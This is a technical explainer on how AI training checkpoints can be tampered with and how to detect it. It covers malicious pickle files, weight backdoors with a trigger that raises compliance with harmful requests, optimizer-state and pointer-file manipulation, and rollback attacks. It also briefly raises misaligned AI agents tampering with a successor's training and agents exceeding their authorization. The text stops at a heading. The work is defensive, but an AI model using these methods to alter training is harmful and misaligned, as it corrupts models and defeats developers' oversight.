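# Tampering with training checkpoints in storage, during asynchronous writes and in peer memory, and the protections against it

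## How a training run saves, copies and restores its state

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a training run needs to continue from a given step. Developers of large AI models save checkpoints throughout a run because hardware fails often, and without a checkpoint the run would have to start over. Each checkpoint passes through several kinds of memory and storage before the run needs it, and anyone with write access to any of them can change it. Tampering with a checkpoint means changing it deliberately, so that the run continues from a state that training never produced.

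Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers also called weights. In each step, thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) process a batch of data and compute a gradient for every parameter, which is the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error. The GPUs add up their gradients over the network and apply an update rule called the optimizer. A large job divides this work among ranks, which are numbered processes that usually drive one GPU each. The ranks wait for one another at every step, so if one GPU drops out, the rest stop too, and the whole job usually restarts from the latest checkpoint. Loading a checkpoint and continuing the run from it is called a resume.

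### How often runs restart

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of these. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and roughly 78% of them were due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times and automation handled the rest, so runs at this scale mostly resume unattended.

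Clusters have grown since. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a paper mostly from Meta, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, they give a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes, which would leave 44% of the time for training. The second failure rate is higher than the first would predict from the number of servers alone, so it is safer to apply each figure only to its own cluster. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, motivate a faster recovery system with a separate projection that the mean time to failure for 131,072 GPUs is 0.23 hours, or about 14 minutes. Smaller jobs fail less often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, reports an average of one abnormal stop every 56.2 hours on a 504-GPU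 cluster that the company helped to run in late 2025.

Every failure throws away the work done since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a failure costs 15 minutes of progress on average, and on 16,384 GPUs that comes to the 4,096 GPU-hours of repeated computation that Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CHECKMATE*, calculate for Llama 3. Saving more often shrinks this loss, but each save can itself hold up training. The standard way to balance the two is the Young/Daly formula. If a save holds up training for δ and failures come M apart on average, then saving every T costs a fraction δ/T of the time, and repeated work costs about T/(2M). The sum is smallest at

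T = √(2δM).

With Lablup's estimates of 18 seconds for δ and 56.2 hours for M, the best interval is about 45 minutes. The actual interval during most of that run was 2 hours 13 minutes, three times as long, and abnormal stops cost 0.98 hours of training each on average. If M fell to 18 minutes while a save still took 18 seconds, the formula would call for a checkpoint every three minutes or so. (It assumes that failures arrive at random and that M is much longer than δ, so this is a rough guide.)

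How often training runs save checkpoints varies a good deal. Salpekar and colleagues write to remote storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes at about 20 seconds per step. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes DeepSeek's system, which typically saved every five minutes.

Besides recovering from hardware failure, operators sometimes go back to a checkpoint because the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, jumps suddenly and does not recover. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) cites such spikes in the models PaLM and GLM-130B and calls rollback to an earlier checkpoint, followed by adjustments, the most viable correction. A security rule that always rejects older checkpoints would prevent this.

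### What a checkpoint holds

Nearly all the data in a checkpoint consists of numbers stored for each parameter. Large runs do much of their arithmetic in low precision, with 2 bytes per weight, because it is faster. Small updates would be lost to rounding at that precision, so the optimizer applies them to a second, full-precision copy of the weights at 4 bytes each. Adam, the usual optimizer for large models, also keeps two 4-byte running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each update. The full-precision weights and the two averages make up the optimizer state.

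That gives 14 bytes per parameter, the rule of thumb in *FastPersist* (2024). *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) quotes 980 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is the same ratio. The table below adds up the bytes for a model the size of Llama 3's largest, and its last column divides the data evenly among 2,048 writing ranks.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | 405 billion parameters | Per writer |
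|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 0.81 TB | 0.40 GB |
| Full-precision weights | 4 | 1.62 TB | 0.79 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 3.24 TB | 1.58 GB |
| Total | 14 | 5.67 TB | about 2.8 GB |

The assumed number of writers is reasonable because large runs often train several identical replicas of the model in parallel on different data, and Salpekar and colleagues point out that only one replica needs to save the weights and optimizer state. If 16,384 GPUs held eight replicas, 2,048 ranks would write the checkpoint. The part that each rank writes is called a shard.

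Some systems save fewer bytes per parameter. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), on the training code behind the open Olmo models, reports a 1,863 GiB checkpoint for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. That is almost exactly 12 bytes per parameter, because Olmo-core saves the full-precision weights and Adam's averages but no separate 2-byte copy of the weights. Checkpoints of the 102-billion-parameter model in Lablup's cluster were about 1,295 GB each, or a little under 13 bytes per parameter. The example above would shrink to 4.86 TB at 12 bytes per parameter. In either case, the working weights, which are roughly what a user downloads when a developer releases a model, are a small part of what the run needs to resume.

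A handful of small items make up the remainder:

- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the updates are at each stage of the run, with the step counter that marks the current place in it;
- the state of the random-number generators, so that random choices continue in the same sequence after a resume;
- the position of the data loader, the component that feeds training data to the model, so that the run neither repeats nor skips data;
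- the configuration of the run.

In the Olmo-core checkpoint, all of this takes up less than 0.04 GiB, but a few bytes of it determine which data the model trains on next and how strongly that data changes its weights.

The last item is a map of where each tensor (an array of numbers, such as the weights of one layer) is stored. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes a ByteDance system in which each rank writes three files, for the model, the optimizer and the extra state, and one global metadata file records which file holds each piece of each tensor. With 2,048 ranks, that would mean 6,144 files and one map. *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), the documentation for the saving library of the training framework PyTorch, specifies a similar layout, with at least one file per rank and a global metadata file. A coordinating rank writes the metadata file at the end, during the commit, the operation that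 marks the checkpoint as complete. Because the map describes tensors and not machines, a later job can load the checkpoint on a different number of GPUs, but the loading code depends on the map to find the right bytes for each tensor.

### Where the copies sit

The 5.67 TB example would take about 2 minutes 20 seconds to reach shared storage at 40.1 GB per second, the average write rate that Lablup measured during saves. Thousands of GPUs would sit idle if they had to wait for the write to finish, so many systems first copy the state out of GPU memory and then write it to storage in the background. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this pattern "copy-persist".

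The copies are stored in several tiers. The fastest is the host memory of the machine that holds the GPU, which is the ordinary memory attached to its central processor. Next is the host memory of another machine in the same job, which holds a copy called a peer replica in case the first machine dies. A solid-state drive inside the first machine usually ranks third, although the order of these last two depends on the speeds of the network and the drive. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes a system named Gemini (unrelated to Google's model) that uses both kinds of host memory together with remote persistent storage.

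The shared tiers lie below these and keep their data when the training machines shut down. A parallel file system spreads files over many storage servers and presents them to all machines as one directory tree, so that thousands of ranks can read and write at once. An object store keeps each piece of data whole under a name, and programs store, fetch or delete it by sending requests over the network. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* lists Meta's Tectonic and the Hadoop file system at ByteDance as examples of distributed file systems, and Ceph as an object store. Object stores are generally slower to respond but easier to expand, so they suit long-term storage of many checkpoints.

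Old checkpoints accumulate in storage. During the 55 days that Lablup analysed, the cluster saved 523 checkpoints, and the data on its shared storage grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB, mainly because of checkpoint files. ByteCheckpoint moves files from solid-state drives to cheaper hard disks once the run no longer reads them often. A long run therefore leaves hundreds of genuine, loadable past states on storage that many machines, and often many people, can reach.

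### Accidental corruption and deliberate change

Data can be corrupted by accident. A crash can leave a file half written, a disk can return a wrong bit, and a faulty GPU can compute a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent data corruption, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that it happened every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models. Even huge errors can be hard to trace. In one case that Salpekar and colleagues describe, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than ten million. Their investigations of such numerical faults took between several hours and several days.

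Four tools for detecting changed data recur in the rest of the subject, and they differ in whom they can stop.

A checksum is a short number computed from a piece of data. A random error in the data almost always changes the checksum. It does not protect against an attacker, who can easily construct different data with the same checksum.

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, also turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so a digest can identify the exact bytes it was computed from.

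A message authentication code is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. The same key is needed to create a valid tag and to check one, so any machine that can check tags can also forge them.

A digital signature removes that weakness by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key for making signatures, and anyone may hold the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one.

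In *Crash-Consistent Checkpointing for AI Training on macOS/APFS*, Jeon (2025), an independent researcher, tested how well plain hashes detect accidental damage to checkpoints. Jeon wrote small test checkpoints on a single computer, each with a manifest file listing its parts and their SHA-256 digests. A further file held the manifest's digest and served as the commit. Jeon then damaged 1,200 checkpoints by flipping bits, overwriting stretches with zeros or cutting files short. The checks caught 1,199 of them and raised no false alarms on 400 undamaged ones. The tensors were tiny and the study left out distributed training, so the result is evidence about the method but not about its overhead at scale.

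Jeon's good result depends on the threat model, which consists of crashes, storage faults and partial writes. Damage from a failing disk is detectable because the data no longer matches its digest. However, an attacker who can write to the same directory can change a shard, rehash it and replace both the manifest and the commit file, so that every check passes. To catch a deliberate change, the digest must be stored where the attacker cannot write or signed with a key the attacker does not have.

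Checking a checkpoint's signature can miss two problems. If a faulty GPU or an intruder on the training machine altered the numbers before they were hashed, the digest matches the altered numbers. A signature on last week's checkpoint also remains valid today, so it doesn't establish freshness, meaning that the checkpoint is the latest valid one and not a genuine older one substituted for it.

### What happens at a resume

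Kim and colleagues divide the state a restarted process needs into two kinds. The new process can create process state, such as network connections and memory buffers, from scratch. Model state, which covers the parameters and the optimizer state, comes from the checkpoint after an ordinary restart. The GPU memory that held it is gone or out of date, so the only other way to recover it is to repeat the training.

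When PyTorch loads a checkpoint, the model first allocates its tensors, which do not yet hold trained values. Each rank then reads the metadata to find which pieces it needs and copies the stored values directly into those tensors. By default, the loader raises an error if the checkpoint lacks a tensor that the model expects, but this is a check on names, so a tensor with the right name and shape but the wrong values still passes.

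When a run resumes from a checkpoint, the next training step draws its batch from the saved position in the data, computes gradients using the restored weights, and updates those weights using the optimizer's saved running averages. The run takes its state from the stored bytes, so anyone who can alter them can change how training continues.

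## What a changed checkpoint can do, and who could change one

Someone who alters a checkpoint can run their own code on the training machines, change the model's weights, alter the optimizer state and the counters that control training, or return the run to a genuine but outdated checkpoint. These effects leave different traces, and a defence against one may not stop another. For example, a file format that cannot contain executable code does not prevent an attacker from changing the weights.

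### Running code on the training machines

Python, the language of most training software, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these instructions can call functions. Whoever writes the file can therefore choose what code runs when someone loads it.

AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing* documents a checkpointing service in Amazon's cloud that uses pickle to read checkpoints back from a bucket (a storage container) in S3, Amazon's object store. Anyone who gains write access to the bucket could plant data that runs as code when the service loads it, and could take control of a company's GPU machines this way even if the machines themselves are closely guarded. AWS therefore counts the bucket as part of the cluster's trust boundary, the set of components that must all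 be trustworthy for the cluster to be secure.

PyTorch's restricted loader, which programmers select with `weights_only=True`, has been the default since version 2.6. PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* limits it to a short list of harmless items, such as the functions that rebuild tensors and a few simple containers, but users can add classes they consider safe.

PyTorch's restricted loader has failed at least twice. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attackers could run commands through a model file in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with the restriction on. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. Ji'an Zhou, who found it, pointed out in the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation had treated the restricted loader as safe. Ubuntu's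 *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a second flaw, in versions before 2.10.0, that could let a malicious checkpoint corrupt memory and possibly run code. The restricted loader is still much safer than plain pickle, but a team that freezes its software for a long training run may keep a known flaw for months.

The restriction also covers only part of a distributed checkpoint. PyTorch 2.7's source code applies it to tensors but uses plain pickle to read the global metadata file, which records where each tensor is stored. Entries that are not tensors go as raw bytes to a separate component, the load planner, so their safety depends on how the planner decodes them. Every rank reads the metadata file when the job resumes, so code hidden in that one small file could run in every process, even if all the tensors were genuine.

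Other training software has had similar problems. OSV's *CVE-2026-24152* (2026), from a public vulnerability database, reports that a malicious checkpoint could run code in versions before 0.15.3 of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training large language models. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), made public in July, describes a flaw in how NVIDIA's NeMo framework parses checkpoints, which NVIDIA has corrected. Both advisories describe attacks in which a person has to open the malicious file, but a training job that resumes unattended opens the file by itself.

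Code that runs this way has the permissions of the training process. It could copy the weights, change the state in GPU memory and write altered data into every later checkpoint. If the process also holds the checkpoint signing key, the altered checkpoints would carry valid signatures. The bytes have to be checked before the loader interprets them, because a later check would run on a machine that the attacker may already control.

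Attackers have hidden executable payloads in model files, according to F5 Labs researchers cited in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The researchers also warn against treating a repository's malware scans as a guarantee.

### Changing the weights

Crude changes to the weights are fairly easy to notice. *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), points out that if an attacker sets many weights to zero, the zeros are easy to see, and that adding random noise makes the loss jump above the values developers log during training. In a separate post, Banerjee adds that developers who have this information may be moving too fast to look at it. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned version of the model elsewhere and replaces the real one with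 it.

A careful change can leave a model's ordinary behaviour almost intact. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues show this in *BADENGRAM* (September 2026) with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They target gated memory, a component of some recent models. It consists of a large table of learned values, which the model looks up by short sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its input, and a much smaller set of fusion parameters. These parameters transform the retrieved values and control how strongly they affect the rest of the computation. The researchers trained only this component, using pairs of inputs that were identical except for the trigger.

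They first tested a model with 14.2 million parameters on an artificial task of sorting inputs into five classes. The model chose the attacker's class 96.6% of the time when the trigger was present and 0.1% of the time on matching inputs without it. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 99.6%. Restoring the clean memory values or closing the gates reduced the attack's success rate to at most 0.32%, so the backdoor worked through the memory.

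The second target was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. Fogel and colleagues changed six tensors, which together hold 32.8 million parameters (0.019% of the model), and did not change the memory table. They made one altered version for each of two standard collections of harmful requests and counted how often the model complied.

| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
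|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The test sets are small, with standard errors of 4.7 and 6.8 percentage points in the bottom row, but the gap between the last two rows is far too large to be chance. Every request came inside a jailbreak prompt, a text designed to weaken a model's refusals. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the version trained on AdvBench scored 84%, against 87% for the original. Someone testing the altered model without knowing the trigger would have had little reason to suspect tampering.

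Comparing bytes can detect changes to a model even when the trigger is unknown. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that checks a model against a signed manifest before loading it. The program accepted the original Qwen files, rejected the altered ones and flagged exactly the six tensors that the attack had changed. The researchers say it would miss a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, as well as any change made after the check or through a compromised signing system. A joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, quoted by Help Net Security, similarly advises that no amount of behavioral testing can establish what an open-weight model is, only how it behaves.

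### Whether the change survives further training

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was a finished model, but a run that resumes from a changed checkpoint keeps updating the weights, perhaps hundreds of thousands of times, which could weaken or erase the attacker's changes.

A change to the weights in a checkpoint lasts only if it is made to the optimizer's full-precision copy. At every step, the optimizer updates this copy and rounds it to produce new working weights. If someone alters only the working weights, the first update overwrites the alteration, although the gradient for that step will have been slightly wrong.

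What happens to a lasting change is much less clear. Fogel and colleagues call their backdoor persistent, but for the small model they describe testing only that its outputs were identical after saving and reloading. Banerjee mentions more relevant evidence from Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiments, in which backdoors implanted by fine-tuning survived standard safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. However, safety training is short compared with the weeks of training that may follow after a run resumes. Banerjee also notes that when poison is introduced early, there are several later opportunities to train it out.

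Judging by how training works, whether a backdoor survives further training seems to depend on which parameters carry it. If the trigger never occurs in the data, the backdoor doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't directly remove it. But training will keep changing any parameters that ordinary inputs also use, and a backdoor in those parameters may fade as a side effect. This applies to the fusion parameters in the Qwen experiment.

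The most effective attack on the small model also changed 72 table rows that the model looks up for pieces of the trigger. Training on clean data would leave these rows nearly untouched unless other token sequences happened to share them. They would then change mainly through weight decay, a common rule that shrinks weights slightly at every step. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, both chosen for illustration, an unused weight loses 0.001% per step and takes about 69,000 steps to halve, or 16 days at 20 seconds per step.

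It would be unwise to rely on further training to undo the effects of a tampered checkpoint. An operator who discovers that a run resumed from one has good reason to return to the last verified checkpoint and repeat the training from there, even if the loss looks normal.

### Changing the optimizer state and the counters

An attacker can also disrupt training without changing any model weights. Adam divides its average of recent gradients by the square root of its average of recent squared gradients, so the second average controls the size of each update. At each step, Adam multiplies this second average by β2 and adds 1 − β2 times the new squared gradient. Common settings for β2 are 0.95 and 0.999.

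Suppose that gradients are steady, so that the second average has settled at a value V, and that someone divides the stored value by 100. After t further steps, the average v_t is given by

v_t / V = 1 − 0.99 · β2^t

and each update is too large by a factor of 1/√(v_t/V). At the first step with β2 = 0.95, the ratio is 1 − 0.9405 = 0.0595, and the update is 4.1 times its proper size. The table shows how quickly the error fades.

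| Steps after the resume | Update size, β2 = 0.95 | Update size, β2 = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 × normal | 9.5 × normal |
| 10 | 1.6 × normal | 7.1 × normal |
| 100 | 1.0 × normal | 3.1 × normal |
| 1,000 | 1.0 × normal | 1.3 × normal |

Summed over all steps, the excess is equivalent to about 20 extra steps of movement at 0.95 and about 1,200 at 0.999. Real gradients would not stay steady while the weights moved this fast, so the calculation is only a guide to the scale. Some runs would probably be little affected, while others might have a loss spike or fail to recover.

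Staff could easily mistake such a spike for the ordinary instability that large runs sometimes show. The evidence also disappears quickly. With β2 at 0.95, the second average is within 1% of its proper value after 100 steps, so the next checkpoint would contain nearly normal optimizer state and weights that had moved too far. Investigators would need the altered checkpoint or a digest of the original to establish the cause.

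If the stored average were instead 100 times too large, updates would start at roughly a tenth of their normal size. With β2 at 0.999, they would still be about a sixth of normal after 1,000 steps. This error would be harder to notice because the loss would fall more slowly than expected but would not spike.

The smallest items in the checkpoint can matter just as much. A changed step counter moves the run to a different point in its learning-rate schedule. A changed data position makes it repeat or skip training data, which may be hard to see in the loss. If the run also reads its dataset's location from the saved configuration, an attacker could edit that location to redirect the run to data they prepared. This would be data poisoning, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the main threat to a model's integrity. Verification that covers only the weights would miss all of these changes.

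### Putting back a genuine older state

Replacing the latest checkpoint with an older one requires no forgery, and the immediate effect is lost work. If a run on 16,384 GPUs resumes from the previous day's checkpoint, it has to repeat about 393,000 GPU-hours of training. An attacker who could do this repeatedly might keep a run from making any progress. The model may suffer little, because the old checkpoint also restores the old data position and the run trains on the same data again. The damage is worse if the operators had gone back and changed something after a loss spike, since an older checkpoint could restore the state they had meant to abandon. The checks at resume have to distinguish a substitution from an authorized rollback.

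An attacker could mix checkpoint shards from different training steps. Shards of the same run usually hold tensors with the same names and shapes, so one can replace another without a loading error. PyTorch records an identifier for each save in the metadata file, but its file-reading code does not check the shards against it. The resumed model might then combine layers from two steps, or current weights with outdated running averages.

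One shard out of 2,048 is about 0.05% of a checkpoint, more than twice the share of parameters that changed in the Qwen experiment. Swapping in an old shard would probably have a much cruder effect, however, because its values were never trained to produce a behaviour of the attacker's choosing. Degraded training is the likelier result. A digest or signature on each shard doesn't detect the mixture of old and new shards, because every shard is genuine. Detecting it requires a signed manifest that ties all the shards to one step.

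### Who has the necessary access

Banerjee and Aarne identify four groups that might attack a model's integrity: states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations. They rate states as the most likely attackers because states have strategic motives, large resources and a record of similar operations against other technologies. For stored checkpoints, classifying attackers by their kind of access is more useful, since a state could obtain any of the kinds below.

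Stealing credentials may be the simplest way to change a checkpoint. A training job needs permission to write checkpoints, and if that permission also allows overwriting, anyone who steals the job's credentials can replace existing checkpoints without access to the GPUs or a flaw in the training software. An engineer's account may be just as useful, particularly if the engineer can start jobs or choose which checkpoint a job resumes from.

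Insiders already have legitimate access and often know which actions nobody monitors. Banerjee and Aarne rate them as moderately likely attackers and single out two kinds. Executives may be able to override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Junior researchers and engineers work directly with training pipelines and weights, and attract less attention. Requiring two people to approve a change makes tampering harder for a junior employee but protects less against an executive who can pressure the second person.

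Storage administrators, including those of an outside cloud provider, may never see the training code but can often replace files, restore old versions and alter access records. Denying them the signing key stops them from signing a new checkpoint, but not from restoring an old one.

A compromised node, a training machine that an attacker controls, is the hardest case for signatures because the attacker can change the numbers before the normal process hashes and signs them. If the node also stores peer replicas, the attacker can alter other machines' data. If all ranks write to one shared directory, the attacker may be able to alter the whole checkpoint, including the metadata file.

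AI agents with access to a cluster could be in any of these positions, depending on their permissions. Banerjee and Aarne describe a misaligned model that tampers with its successor's training to pass on its goals. They point out that such a model would have ample opportunity, because companies want their models to automate AI research. They judged that the models of the time probably couldn't tamper in this way, but agents went beyond their authorization in incidents in 2026, so that judgment is a weak basis for giving agents broad write access.

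The public attacks they cite involved training data, not stored checkpoints. In one, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which later let users bypass the model's safeguards. The public record may be a poor guide to how often sabotage happens. Banerjee notes that victims are reluctant to disclose it and attackers have no reason to advertise it.

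### How protection against tampering differs from protection against theft

In information security, theft violates confidentiality and tampering violates integrity. Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI developers and governments have neglected integrity. They say it has no framework equivalent to an earlier RAND report on preventing the theft of model weights.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, extends its earlier work on weight security. It proposes 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue by NIST, the US standards institute, to address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. Organizations should be able to introduce the controls within six to twelve months. They are meant to defend against organized criminals and insiders. Banerjee and Aarne exclude criminals because tampering pays poorly compared with stealing weights or demanding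 ransoms. Only insiders appear in both threat models, so a developer prepared for the attackers in SL3 may not be prepared for a state that wants to alter a training run.

Many precautions help against both theft and tampering. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns that stolen or altered weights can lead to copied models, degraded performance or targeted attacks. It recommends keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices to reduce both risks.

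Other precautions help against only theft or only tampering. Limits on outgoing traffic can slow a thief, who has to move 0.81 TB out to steal the working weights of a 405-billion-parameter model. Someone tampering with a checkpoint only has to move the changed parameters in, and those changed in the Qwen experiment would occupy about 66 MB at 2 bytes each. Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, but it does not stop someone with write permission from replacing the file through the normal storage service. Each extra copy is another target for a thief, but a separately controlled copy lets the operator compare and restore data after tampering.

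Integrity is also harder to verify during training than afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne explain that a finished model can be compared with a reference hash, but weights change too often during training to have a stable one. As a remedy, they consider recording the weights, gradients, optimizer state and data at every step, but expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. With a 5.67 TB checkpoint and a step every 20 seconds, the checkpoints alone would take up about 24.5 petabytes a day.

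A saved checkpoint avoids this difficulty. Its contents should not change between when it is written and when the run loads it, so a digest computed at the start of that period can be used to check them at the end. This check cannot detect changes made before the first digest is computed, and in most large runs the data passes through several buffers before anything can compute one.

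## The asynchronous write from GPU memory to a finished checkpoint

An asynchronous save writes the checkpoint to storage in the background, so training pauses only while the state moves out of GPU memory. ByteDance's MegaScale system, made public in 2024, worked this way on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. Each GPU worker copied its state to host memory within several seconds and resumed training, while a background process moved the copy to a Hadoop file system. After a failure, one worker read each shared part of the state and broadcast it to the others that needed it. This saved bandwidth, but one altered file would thereby have reached every replica of the model.

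PyTorch's `async_save` function has the same two stages, with a documented completion signal for each. The staging signal arrives when the local copy is complete, and the upload signal arrives when the whole checkpoint has finished saving. Neither signal means that the data has been checked. Between the two signals, host memory holds the only complete copy of that training step, because the GPUs have continued training.

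### Copying the state out of GPU memory

The copy must capture a single moment in training. *Asynchronous Checkpointing*, a guide to the JAX checkpointing library Orbax, explains that training has to wait for the copy because further updates would corrupt the checkpoint. PyTorch 2.9 added an option that shortens the wait by copying in the background during the next step's forward and backward passes, which read the weights but do not change them. According to PyTorch's *Asynchronous Saving with Distributed Checkpoint (DCP)*, the training loop must still wait for the staging signal before the optimizer runs. Otherwise the buffer could hold some values from one step and some from the next, and a digest computed afterwards would not reveal the error because it would match the mixed values.

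Each rank needs enough host memory for its own shard. With 2.8 GB shards and eight GPUs per machine, that is about 22 GB per machine. By default, PyTorch's new stager places the copy in shared memory so that a separate checkpoint process can read it without copying it again. Any process that can open this memory for writing can change the copy. That usually includes other processes under the same user account and processes run by the machine's administrator.

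An ordinary buffer disappears when the save ends, but a pinned buffer, which the operating system keeps in physical memory so that GPU copies run faster, can stay in place for the life of the job. Changing the pinned buffer after the upload doesn't affect the stored checkpoint, and the next save overwrites the change. If the machine fails during staging, the copy is lost and the run has to resume from an earlier checkpoint.

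### Serializing and writing the shards

The next step is serialization, which turns the tensors into a stream of bytes. PyTorch does this in a thread of the training process by default, but it can use a separate process instead. It offers this option because Python normally lets only one thread of a process run Python code at a time, so a checkpoint thread slows down the training code, as Wright, Vadakkanchery and colleagues (2025) explain in *6x faster Async Checkpointing in PyTorch, using Cached Plans, no GIL contention*.

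Their test trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 1,856 GPUs. Staging blocked training for 0.78 seconds, but the background work took about 436 seconds. They cut the background time to about 67 seconds by using a separate process and reusing the plan for what each rank writes, although the first save of a run still took the full time. The change also shortens the time that data stays in host memory, but it doesn't create a security boundary, because the training process can still write to the memory it shares with the checkpoint process.

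NVIDIA's asynchronous writer builds on PyTorch's. NVIDIA's *Async Checkpointing* describes two designs, one that starts a temporary process for each save and one that keeps a persistent process running. NVIDIA has since deprecated the first. In the persistent design, according to NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.async_utils*, the background process copies the tensors from the GPU and then signals the training process to continue. The background process therefore has access to the live tensors. An attacker who controlled it could alter every later checkpoint and perhaps the training state.

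The background process can divide the writing further. The writer published by NVIDIA (2024) can start several child processes that each write one file, while the version in NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.filesystem_async* uses threads. Child processes normally run under the same account as their parent, so this choice makes little difference to who can change the data.

Some software writes data to a local file before uploading it. A function in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.checkpoint* writes data to a temporary file, forces it onto the disk and then uploads it if the destination is a web address. Python gives only the account that created such a file permission to read and write it, but an administrator or any other process under that account can still change it. The file stays on the drive until the upload and cleanup finish, and a crash can leave it there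 much longer.

PyTorch's standard file writer skips the local file. In version 2.7, it writes each shard directly to the destination under its final name and by default forces it onto the disk (*Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.filesystem*). Any account with write permission on the destination can change the shard from the time its first byte is written until someone deletes the checkpoint. A failed save leaves complete and partial shards without a metadata file.

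Uploads to an object store usually fail more cleanly. The client can send a large object in parts, and the object appears under its name only when the client completes the upload. Parts from an abandoned upload may remain in the store until someone removes them.

PyTorch's checkpoint writer is designed to save into an empty directory, but by default it allows overwriting. If the directory already holds a checkpoint, the writer replaces the shards one by one while the old metadata file is still there. A crash partway through could leave a directory that looks complete but mixes two saves. Operators can avoid this by giving every checkpoint its own directory and turning overwriting off.

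### Reports from the ranks and the commit

When the ranks finish writing, each sends the coordinating rank a list of what it wrote. In PyTorch 2.7, every entry gives a file path, a position within the file and a length, but no digest. The coordinator collects the entries into a metadata file, which it writes under a temporary name and forces to disk. It then deletes any older metadata file and commits the checkpoint by giving the new file its final name. If the job fails before this renaming, the shards may all be intact, but the loader can't locate the tensors in them.

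NVIDIA's writer checks more carefully for failed workers. Each worker puts its results or an error message in a queue, and the training process raises an error if the number of results does not match the number of files. The final steps run only after the background work has finished on all ranks, and a failure on one rank raises an error on every rank. These checks would not detect a changed weight, because a shard with altered values has the same path, position and length as the original.

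The reports could carry digests too, which would give the coordinator everything it needs for a manifest, though no protection against a compromised rank.

PyTorch also has an experimental mode in which the ranks save without coordinating. Each rank then writes its own metadata file, so a checkpoint from 2,048 ranks has 2,048 small files to protect and no single file that marks the commit.

Other libraries use different commit methods. Orbax saves into a temporary directory and offers an atomic rename, which makes the whole checkpoint appear under its final name in one operation. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel* describes a marker that labels a directory as in progress. The software removes the marker only after it has saved every component and published the checkpoint, and a resuming job skips any directory that still has the marker.

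All these methods distinguish finished saves from unfinished ones, but someone with write access can imitate the signs of a finished save. Adding an in-progress marker to a good checkpoint could also make a job skip it and resume from an older one.

### The pointer to the latest checkpoint

Many training systems keep a small pointer to the checkpoint that a restarted job should load. In Megatron-LM, it is a text file named `latest_checkpointed_iteration.txt`. In the version hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, this file should contain either a step number or the word "release". A similar function in verl, a reinforcement learning library, reads the step number, builds the matching path and checks only that the path exists.

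The pointer normally stays in use until the next save updates it, which in many runs is half an hour later. During that time, anyone who can edit the file can make the next resume load an older checkpoint by changing a few digits. A crash after the commit but before the pointer update also leaves the pointer outdated, and the run then resumes one checkpoint earlier than necessary. An investigator who finds an outdated pointer therefore can't tell from the file alone whether someone tampered with it.

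Deleting the pointer could do more damage. NVIDIA documents a setting called `exit_on_missing_checkpoint`, which is off by default. When it is off, a job that cannot find its checkpoint starts from random weights instead of stopping. An unattended job might then train a new model for hours before anyone noticed, so large runs have good reason to turn the setting on. Operators can also name a specific step in the job's configuration, which overrides the pointer, but this protects against a changed pointer file only if the attacker cannot also edit the configuration.

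### Where to compute the digest

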